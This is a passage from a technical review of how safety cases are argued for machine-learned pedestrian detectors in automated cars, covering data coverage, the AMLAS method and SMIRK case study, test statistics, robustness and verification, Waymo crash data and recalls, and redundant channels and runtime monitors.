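
At 100 images per combination, the team would need 39 million labelled images. Five values are also coarse for something like rain, which varies continuously. Hawkins and colleagues give a smaller example with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which still makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps don't matter.

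Many combinations are also too rare to collect by waiting for them to occur. If a tenth of the pedestrians a car meets are out at night, a twentieth are in rain and one in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and these factors are independent, then one encounter in 200,000 involves all three.

One substitute is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of each other condition. Eight conditions with five values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 700 to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed, and in practice a few dozen are enough. This is far fewer than testing every combination would take, but it works only if combinations of two conditions are enough to expose most failures. Forty tests would cover at most 2,240 of the 7,000 possible combinations of three values, such as a person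 pushing a bicycle, at night, away from a crossing.

Teams can also make sure their data cover situations already known to be critical, such as a child running out from between parked cars or a pedestrian against a low sun. They can find these in accident records and in their own test failures. Listing critical situations helps teams focus on cases where people could get hurt, which pairwise coverage doesn't do because it gives harmless and deadly combinations equal weight. But accident records mostly leave out failures peculiar to networks, such as failing to detect someone in a patterned coat.

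CV-HAZOP is a more systematic way to search for conditions that disturb computer vision. Oliver Zendel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology introduced it in 2015, adapting the hazard and operability study from the chemical industry. In that study, a team takes each parameter of a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, and uses guide words like "more", "less" and "none" to ask what would happen if it changed. CV-HAZOP applies guide words to the light sources, the air, the objects in the scene and the camera. For a pedestrian at night, "more" light sources could mean dazzling headlights, "less" contrast could mean a dark coat against a dark hedge, and "less" transparent air could mean fog. The team then checks whether its data contain each disturbance. The search therefore depends less on what happens to come to mind, although people still choose the parameters and imagine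 the effects.

### Simulated images

A simulator can produce situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage. It also labels every image exactly, because it records where it drew each person. But a safety argument that relies on simulated images must also assume that the detector responds to them as it would to real ones in every way that matters for safety.

Hawkins and colleagues want developers to identify the differences between the simulation and the road and show that they do not matter. The simulator might need its own approval process. A team could film real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and compare the detector's errors. If the detector missed 5% of people in real dusk and 1% in simulated dusk, the simulated results for dusk would be misleading. The team most needs the simulator for cases such as a child running in front of a fast car, but there may be no real recordings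 of these to compare. It then has to assume that a simulator that is accurate for ordinary scenes is also accurate for these.

If a dataset mixes real and simulated images and most of its dangerous scenes are simulated, the network may learn to recognise danger partly by rendering flaws, which are absent on the road.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building the safety case of a learned component while developing the component itself. It is mainly for models that developers train on labelled data before use. Each of its six stages ends with part of the argument, for which the guidance supplies a template in Goal Structuring Notation:

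1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, taking into account what other components and people can catch.
2. Safety requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and check them through expert review or simulation.
3. Data: they write data requirements under the four headings above, collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and justify any gaps.
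4. Learning: developers train several candidate models, compare them on the internal test set and record why they chose one.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the model on the verification set, or prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the system, monitor assumptions such as daylight, plan for the errors they expect and test the whole system in realistic scenarios.

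A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the model does badly in bright sunlight, for example, the team may have to collect more sunny images.

Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so the data argument has to show only that the data make a safe model possible. AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input, so it does not replace the breakdown of the whole car's risk. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have since applied AMLAS and related methods to several driving systems, including the part of Baidu's Apollo that predicts where other road users will go.

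### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lets outsiders check an entire AMLAS argument. A Swedish group from the research institute RISE and several engineering companies published the software for their pedestrian emergency brake, the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for, and 185 gigabytes of images.

SMIRK can only brake. When the radar detects an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. Another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects absurd results such as a flying pedestrian. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes as hard as it can.

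The ODD is deliberately tiny. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

All the images come from a simulator. The group used eight human figures and ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the walking speed, direction and distance. They added 100 scenarios with simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, for which the car should not brake. They also replaced the word "sufficient" in Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements with specific ranges, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres.

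To balance the data, the group had to choose which distribution of people to match. Children and teenagers make up 23% of Sweden's population, 27% of the people in pedestrian accidents and 12% of those killed. The group roughly matched the proportions among those killed, so 12.5% of the data show children, but it increased the share of women from 31% to 37.5% to reduce possible gender bias.

The network trained on only three figures, all adults. The verification set of 208,884 images contains three others: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran the tests. This setup is much more demanding than a random split, although all the figures come from the same simulator. The table gives the results on the verification set.

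| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as first stated, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

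The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so the detector's true recall is higher than 96.1%. The group concluded that the complete component met every requirement. This is doubtful for the last row, because the group first required that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss but later tested against a limit of 3%, and the component meets only the looser limit. The group took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from crash risk, and then confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it.

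### The check for unfamiliar images

The detector alone produced too many false positives, so the safety case depends on an out-of-distribution check, which rejects images unlike the training data. For this check, SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is accurate for the kinds of image the network trained on, so a large difference from the original suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The check was unreliable at close range, so the group switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

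The check rejected every simple shape, but it also rejected people. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. The paper counts men, women and children separately, and misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for 92% of the increase. The only man in the verification set is the construction worker. None of the training figures was a construction worker, and the check apparently rejected him because he differed too much from them.

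This is dangerous because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, and real road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in the road. SMIRK braked in all four main full-system scenarios with the worker, but the image results show that a check meant to prevent needless braking can reject people missing from the training data.

### Full-system tests and their limits

For the full-system tests, the group divided the possible encounters with pedestrians into 2,430 combinations and used a pairwise tool to reduce them to 25 scenarios. These can't cover every pair of values, although the paper says they do. Six human figures and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs. The child, for instance, never walks straight towards the car. Some pairs may have been left out because they would not lead to a collision, but the scenarios include the businesswoman walking straight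 towards the car, so the same approach by the child would lead to one too.

SMIRK started braking in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the businesswoman starts 20 metres ahead and runs towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hits her at 15.99 m/s. This is puzzling because the car had about a second before impact, and hard braking would normally take several metres per second off its speed in that time. The test still counts as a pass because it required only that the car start braking.

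The group warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and has not systematically examined which parts of the argument would carry over to one. They expect the data and deployment stages to change most. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the data include hardly any of the bushes, signs and shadows that the network might mistake for a person. All the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. In earlier work, members of the group found that very similar tests in two simulators could give considerably different results.

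The companies were also so wary of legal liability that the group largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The group accepts that this weakens the work. A carmaker would have the same worry with far more at stake, which may be one reason complete safety cases are hard to find.

### Conditions nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that a team can judge whether data are representative only for the conditions it has thought to list. SMIRK's list of pedestrian types, for example, came from the simulator's catalogue, which contained adults in various clothes, boys and male road workers. The data could therefore include "all types of pedestrians" without any wheelchair users, girls or people pushing bicycles.

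Random sampling partly solves the problem of unlisted features, because a random sample of encounters contains them in roughly the right proportions. If one pedestrian in 1,000 carries an umbrella that hides the head, 20,000 random encounters with pedestrians will include about 20 such people, even if nobody thought of umbrellas. But test drives are rarely random, since someone chooses the routes, hours and seasons. Even a random sample of 20,000 encounters will probably miss a feature that occurs once in a million.

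Engineers can also use unexplained errors to extend the list. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues did this for a much simpler task in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*. Their system uses tyre noise, recorded by microphones in the wheel housings, to determine whether the road is dry. The dangerous error is to report a dry road when it isn't. The team listed properties of the tyres, the road surface and the medium that carries the sound, but there were still too many combinations to test. Experts reduced the number by judging which properties could affect one another. The team tested only the largest and smallest tyres, for example, because they saw no sign that tyre size interacted with anything else.

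Those judgements could be wrong, so the team also drove the system on test tracks and public roads, and revised the list whenever the listed properties could not explain the system's behaviour. This is the most convincing reply to the objection, because the engineers can use the driving results to correct their judgements. However, it works only for errors that somebody notices. A reviewer can spot a missed pedestrian in a recording, but only if the team reviews enough recordings and does not rely on the same detector to select them.

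A narrow ODD reduces the number of unlisted conditions, and a check for unfamiliar inputs may catch some that remain, but with the drawback that the construction worker example illustrates. None of these measures shows that the list is complete. This leaves a gap in the Bosch argument at G2, the claim that the environment is well defined and the training data reflect it.

In industry, the list also changes while engineers are working from it. The practitioners Saeeda and Abraham interviewed in 2025 described frequent upgrades to cameras, lidar and radar, each of which can change the resolution, range or field of view. If nobody updates the design and test documents, the requirements no longer match the sensors. Under the relevance requirements of Gauerhof and colleagues, the team would also have to show that images from the old camera still represent what the new one records, or record them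 again.

New functions and new markets have a similar effect. When a system that detected objects starts to predict their paths, it needs requirements for timing and confidence that teams may assume without writing down. One engineering manager said that the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP used to be the only set of tests to meet, but countries now adapt the tests to their own needs. A data set that was complete for the first version of a car may therefore have gaps for the next, even if the roads have not changed.

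## What testing and analysis show about a trained model

Even a data set that represents the road well is only a sample of what a car will meet. Engineers need statistics to estimate the miss rate on the road from errors in the sample, and the estimate depends heavily on how many independent trials the sample contains.

### A test without failures

Suppose a detector fails in each trial with an unknown probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so engineers can rule out every value of *p* that gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound:

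1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and a million give 3 × 10⁻⁶. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 7.8/n with three. ISCaP's margin for sampling error is the same general kind of bound, at 99% confidence.

In BMW's example of the partly blocked lane, the car may fail at most once in 2 million encounters. If a team observed 2 million encounters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, three times the limit. A car that only just met the limit would have a 37% chance of completing that many encounters without a failure, and a somewhat worse car could easily do so too. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit, the team would need 6 million encounters without a failure.

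The rule also assumes that the team drew the trials at random from the conditions of use, that nobody changed the model, and that somebody would have noticed every failure. Reusing a test set also undermines the rule. If developers look at the failures, retrain the network and test it again on the same images, a clean result partly reflects that they fixed the network's errors on those particular images.

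### A million frames are not a million trials

Test data for perception usually come from video, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. Suppose a team tests a detector on a million frames, in 10,000 clips of 100 frames each. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

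Here *m* is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip. If ρ is 0.5, the million frames are worth

1,000,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 19,800

independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound is therefore about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and not 3 × 10⁻⁶. A team that ignored the correlation would report a bound 50 times too low.

The formula is only an approximation here, because statisticians derived it for the precision of averages. It also needs a value for ρ, which the team can't estimate from a test without failures because every frame has the same result. The team could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the network that failed more often, or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, in which each clip counts as one observation and the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴.

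Clips can depend on one another too. If all 10,000 came from 40 drives, and failures depended mainly on the weather and the camera on each drive, the test could provide little more evidence than 40 independent trials. The bound would then be about 7%.

Counting encounters with pedestrians is often simpler than counting frames. An encounter is a failure if the detector misses the person for long enough to be dangerous. This removes the correlation between frames from the calculation and measures something closer to a crash, but it makes *n* much smaller. To increase *n*, the team has to record more people in more places and on more days, because longer clips of the same people don't help.

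### From a measurement to a claim

Random sampling is one way to justify a step from a test result to a claim about the road. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, ask what would justify that step for any kind of evidence. They start with the contract from the Bosch argument of 2017, written as a formula:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

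*M* is the trained model. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions, for instance that at least half of a pedestrian is visible. G(i, M(i)) means that the model's output for this input meets the guarantee, for instance that it reports her. Since no one expects a trained detector to do this for every input, the claim in the safety case is about a probability:

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > ContractPerformance

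Engineers can't observe this probability directly. They take a set *S* of inputs that meet the assumptions, calculate some measure E(S), such as the share of tests passed, and compare it with a target. The evidence supports the claim if

E(S) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > ContractPerformance

The inference represented by the arrow is the difficult part to justify. Statistical methods can justify it, at a stated level of confidence, when the evidence is a random sample of independent trials. Most other evidence needs a separate argument. Burton and colleagues offer the formulas as a way to discuss the conditions, not as a complete mathematical model.

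In a draft of the paper, Burton and colleagues also negate the contract, which gives testers the goal of finding an input that meets the assumptions but breaks the guarantee. A program can vary a simulated scene, for example by moving a pedestrian or dimming the light, until the detector misses the pedestrian. This can find faults much faster than random testing. But the failure rate among the inputs it tried can't be used as an estimate of the failure rate on the road, because the program was looking for failures.

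The 2019 paper marks six points at which the argument needs separate support for confidence:

1. The assumptions about the operational design domain and the interfaces to other components are valid.
2. The performance required of the model is enough to meet the safety requirements of the whole system.
3. The training process, the type of model and its settings lead to a model that meets its requirements.
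4. The training data are sufficient for such a model.
5. The test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.
6. The evidence from those test data is sufficient to support it.

The breakdown of the car's risk supports point 2, for example, and the data requirements of Gauerhof and colleagues support point 4. Burton and colleagues concentrate on points 5 and 6, from which they derive four questions for any kind of evidence:

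- Can it reveal the faults that would break the performance requirements?
- Does the quantity it measures correlate with the performance that matters?
- Is the sample representative of all inputs?
- Can engineers extrapolate the result to all inputs, even if some causes of error are unknown?

A precise measurement can still be irrelevant to safety. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a landing system that draws a box around the runway, then uses the box's contents to work out the aircraft's position. A box that cuts off the last tenth of the runway, including two corners, can have an intersection over union of 0.9, while one that contains the whole runway but is 30% too large gets only 0.77. The smaller box is worse despite its higher score, because it leaves only two corners visible and the position estimate becomes unreliable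 with fewer than three. The paper therefore counts a detection as robust only if the box also covers the entire runway.

### What a pass rate hides

Burton and colleagues applied their questions to the requirement that a detector find partly hidden people, such as someone behind a pram. The usual evidence would be the pass rate on test images that include such people. To see what that pass rate leaves out, they trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a public dataset of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. They then searched the network for feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. A feature map is a grid of numbers that indicates where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

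In 383 test images from Munich, the lower half of every detected pedestrian was covered. A map counted as active for a pedestrian if its average value was higher over the lower part of the pedestrian's box than over the whole image. The ten maps listed were active for 80% to 85% of the visible lower bodies and for 5% to 25% of the covered ones. In one map, the share fell from 84.6% to 5%.

A pass rate shows how often the detector missed someone, but not what the network was relying on. Two detectors could have the same pass rate on these images, one by recognising heads and shoulders and the other by recognising legs. The detector that relies on legs is more dangerous on a street where parked cars hide people's legs. An engineer who knows that a detector relies on legs can add suitable test images or retrain part of the network.

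However, the experiment doesn't establish that SqueezeNet relied too much on legs. The team chose these maps because they respond to lower bodies, so we would expect a drop when lower bodies are covered. Other maps may respond to heads and make up for the loss. The paper does not report how many of the covered pedestrians the detector missed. Covering upper halves as well and comparing the two miss rates would have been more informative.

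The paper also applies the four questions to ordinary test data and to a 2017 method that exhaustively searches for small, harmful changes to a chosen image.

| Question | Test data | Search around chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Finds faults? | Shows overall performance, but can miss systematic weaknesses and poor robustness | Only those that the defined changes bring out |
| Measures the relevant thing? | Yes for realistic images, if conditions match those on the road | Link to performance on the road is unclear |
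| Representative? | Probably shares biases with the training data and may lack rare cases | Depends on which images the team starts from |
| Extrapolates? | Limited by the size and spread of the data | No clear method |

### Robustness against attacks

Testers usually measure a network's robustness by attacking it. They use its weights to calculate which change to an image, within a fixed size limit, would do the most damage. One kind of attack makes the detector stop reporting objects. A common limit on the change is 2, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, a change of this size alters each value by only about 0.4% of its range, or one step in 255.

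Developers often respond with adversarial training, in which they attack the training images and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. The result tends to depend on which attacks they used. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limited the network's sensitivity directly. They built most of a detector from layers that can't amplify a change, so that for the part that classifies objects

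‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

where *x* is the image, δ the change, *g* the network's output and *L* a known constant. They left the part that positions the boxes without such a limit.

The detectors were compared by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, both the new and the ordinary design had adversarial training, and the new one scored up to 15 points higher under attacks that neither had trained on. On the KITTI driving images, the new design improved robustness and largely preserved performance on unaltered images.

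The limit on sensitivity is useful progress, but it doesn't yet guarantee anything about the final list of objects. After the network has run, the detector discards weak and duplicate boxes, and a small change in a score can alter which ones it keeps. Lébé and colleagues say guaranteed defences for object detection are still at an early stage. They also left out detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network, because limiting the sensitivity of one of a transformer's main components is an open problem.

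Judged by the four questions, this evidence is weakest on relevance. Darkening a medium-grey image of the same size by a tenth would use 13 times the budget, so a detector could withstand every attack within the budget and still miss pedestrians at dusk. A successful attack is better evidence, because it casts doubt on G4, the Bosch argument's claim about uniform behaviour. But it doesn't show how often such changes occur on the road, so engineers can't convert the result into a value for X3.

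### Proofs about networks

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Formal verification is meant to prove that no input in a defined set makes the network break a requirement. A typical verification program works through the network layer by layer, calculating limits for the values in each layer from the limits in the one before. If the final limits are too wide to show whether the requirement holds, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each.

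Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an object-detection task based on the detector YOLOv2. The task replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels to keep verification manageable. A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 770 times as many pixels. The pedestrian who was 8 pixels wide at 100 metres would be about a fifth of a pixel wide in the small image. The program has to prove that at least one box still reports the same object, with enough confidence, after any allowed change to the image. This covers one kind of miss, but not false positives or the steps that produce the final list.

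Realistic changes are also hard to express. The competition's task on indoor scenes uses camera movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, the van's camera in the Bosch example was 60 centimetres higher.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) handles larger camera movements when the scene is mostly flat. For a flat object such as a road sign, geometry gives an exact formula for how each pixel changes when the camera moves, and the paper derives limits from it that a verification program can use. In one illustration the camera turns by up to 10 degrees. The researchers found that several networks from the competition were systematically vulnerable to such changes, and that a network that judges whether a runway is visible also had weaknesses. The method suits signs,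 road markings and runways, but not pedestrians, who aren't flat. The formula also ignores that when a camera moves sideways or upwards, nearby objects hide different parts of what is behind them.

The competition revealed a problem for G5, the claim about differences between the training computer and the car. Some inputs that broke a requirement on one machine did not break it on another, because the machines round numbers differently. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. In the main track, the tolerance raised the number of wrong or unsupported answers from 62 to 495. Most of these came from a program whose "safe" verdicts are not strict proofs, but the rise shows how many cases lay at the boundary. A carmaker would want proofs that allow for the arithmetic of the car's chip.

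A proof is the best possible answer to the question about finding faults, but only for the set of images it covers. A proof that the output is stable also doesn't show that the output is right. To make a claim about all images, a team would have to draw images at random and try to prove the requirement for each. If it succeeded for 1,000 independent images, the 3/n rule would let it claim, with 95% confidence, that the requirement fails for at most 0.3% of images. The proofs strengthen each trial, but the team still needs a representative sample.

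### Explanations

The SqueezeNet experiment uses one of a family of methods that try to explain a network's output, often by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it. These methods are good at suggesting causes of error. If the area highlighted for a pedestrian is mostly the test site's fence, an engineer has a reason to doubt the detector that no pass rate from that site would have given her.

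Highlighted areas can mislead, though, because they can look plausible even when the network's answer also depends on the rest of the image. A verified explanation is stricter. It identifies a set of pixels, preferably a small one, that guarantees the same answer if left unchanged, however the other pixels change within a given limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *FAME* (2026) are about explanations of this kind. They require proofs about the network, so the obstacles to proving things about large detectors apply to them too.

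Explanations do poorly on the other three questions. They don't produce a quantity that engineers could compare with X3, and a person can examine only a limited number of images. Their natural use in a safety case is to find defeaters. If an explanation suggests that the detector relies on legs, the team can test it on 1,000 people without visible legs and measure how often it detects them.

### Counting miles instead

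All this evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns a single component. An alternative is to count crashes as the cars drive.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far they would have to drive. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was no worse, it would have to cover

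3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

Commercial fleets have since driven farther than test fleets could. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

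| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48% for those with injuries.

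The figures for serious injuries imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is uncertain, but even if the true average were 8.8, the top of its 95% range, the reduction would still be 85%. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to only about 3 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough for a conclusion. For this reason, Waymo does not report deaths separately.

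The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, reached a similar result with older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge from brief descriptions which crashes belonged in the second group, and they counted 64 in driverless operation. The reduction in these crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

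### Whether outcomes can replace the argument

Outcome data have advantages over arguments about components because nobody has to list the causes of error, guess the correlation between frames or work out how a missed detection leads to a crash. The PointPillars example needed a lot of careful analysis to reach a bound of one crash every 5,000 kilometres for a single driving situation. Delay can also cause harm, and Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing automated cars that are only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

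But crash data arrive only after the public has taken the risk. Someone had to decide to send out the first driverless car before the fleet had any driverless miles. Even Waymo, the company with the most outcome evidence, makes such decisions by judging each new version with simulations and other tests, not crash statistics. It argues in a safety case that this process is adequate and uses the crash data as a later check.

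Results for one version of the software may not hold for the next. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains the company's account to the US road-safety regulator, describes how this affected an existing feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses. The software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles in November.

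The detectors were working, and the feature was old. The fault came from a change elsewhere in the system, the kind of problem G6 covers for perception. No collision occurred, so the fault did not affect any of the crash rates in the table. Waymo found it by monitoring how often its cars passed stopped school buses, a far more sensitive measure than crashes.

The repair may not have been sufficient either. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the company said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

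Waymo could calculate crash rates for each release, but it mostly pools them because smaller samples give weaker results. Suppose a release drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. Human drivers would have about 4 crashes with serious injuries over that distance. If the release had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 3 in 20 million miles, or 0.15 per million, which is only 29% below the human rate. Crashes with any injury are common enough for a useful check, since human drivers would have about 75 over the same distance and Waymo, at its past rate, about 13. For the most serious harm, the evidence for a new release has to come from earlier releases, and someone has to argue that the changes don't invalidate it.

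The same applies to new places. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, because the company had driven too little on them, and none of the five areas it covers has much snow. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Days later, the company issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Outsiders can't make even the basic comparison for other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

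## Limiting harm from the errors that remain

A car with an imperfect detector can still be safe if other measures catch the detector's dangerous errors in time, so Waymo's low crash rates don't mean that its detectors find everyone. Fränzle, in *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, describes traditional safety mechanisms as bridging the gap between how well perception performs and how safe the whole driving function is. That gap can be wide, as in BMW's example of the partly blocked lane, where a detector that found the obstacle in 95% of encounters would fail 100,000 times as often as is acceptable.

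The usual mechanisms are different sensors and algorithms in parallel, checks over time, estimates of uncertainty, detection of unfamiliar inputs and a fallback manoeuvre. Each helps only if whatever misled the detector doesn't disable the mechanism too.

### Two channels and the causes they share

Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either of them reports something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million. Reliability engineers often correct such figures with a common-cause fraction β, the share of each channel's misses whose cause affects both. If *p* is the miss rate of each channel, the chance that both miss is about

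β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

With β at 5%, this is 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one object in 20,000. This small overlap makes the joint miss rate about 50 times higher than simply multiplying the two channels' rates would suggest. The overlap also changes what is worth improving. If engineers cut each channel's miss rate to one in 10,000 and β stays at 5%, the joint rate falls only tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Adding a third channel that the same causes affect would hardly help.

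Fog can have this effect even if neither channel influences the other. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses 5% of objects, and that each misses 0.05% in clear air. Each channel's average miss rate is still about one in 1,000. But in fog both channels miss the same object about once in 400 encounters, and over all weather the joint rate is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 25 times the figure for independent channels. Fog scatters light, which affects both cameras and lidar. It affects radar much less, which is a good reason to include radar.

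Shared training data are harder to notice than fog. Two networks with different designs will probably both do badly on people under umbrellas if they were trained on the same images and none showed an umbrella. Shared labels are worse, because testing can fail to reveal the errors they cause. If the labels leave out half-hidden pedestrians, both networks will miss them, and a test labelled by the same annotators will not record the misses. The measured β would then be too low for the cause that matters most.

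One way to limit harm is to add a secondary perception path that doesn't use machine learning. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a test car called Autonomoose with such a path, which uses lidar to mark which cells of a grid around the car contain a static obstacle. Gaps in training data can't affect this path because it isn't trained, and it doesn't need to identify an obstacle to detect it. However, it can also make the car brake for harmless objects, which Czarnecki calls the "plastic bag" problem.

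Redundancy usually brings more false alarms. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the car reacts when either channel detects an object, so the car also reacts to every false alarm from each channel. If the car waits until both channels agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses about two objects in 1,000, twice as many as with one channel. BMW's rule that two of three sensors must agree is a compromise between reacting to any one sensor and waiting for all of them.

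Engineers also need a lot of data to show that two channels rarely miss together. By the 3/n rule, a team needs 60,000 independent encounters without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. A team that claims the lower rate after testing each channel separately has only assumed a value for β.

### Checks over time

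People do not vanish between two frames, so a pedestrian who disappears from the list of objects is probably still there. Burton proposed a plausibility check of this kind in 2018, and Yang and Wang built one and measured its performance.

Yang and Wang (2025) wrote what a detector should do as a formal rule in *Taming Silent Failures*. If the detector classifies an object less than 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must report that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for as long as it stays in the area. A program translates the rule into a small monitor that runs beside the detector and uses only its inputs and outputs. In one simulated run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames because the car had turned towards a low sun. The monitor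 raised an alarm both times.

Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden people. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, which puts an upper bound of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate per run. If each run lasted a minute, a rate at that bound would mean about two false alarms an hour.

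The detection rate of 93.5% is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted as failures the runs in which the detector's output broke the rule that the monitor checks. In the two misses, which are more informative, the detector confidently gave the pedestrian another label, such as "statue", so the rule about pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that a real pedestrian must not be labelled a statue, but a car on the road doesn't have the true label. A rule that the car could apply, such as that statues don't walk, would have to concern movement.

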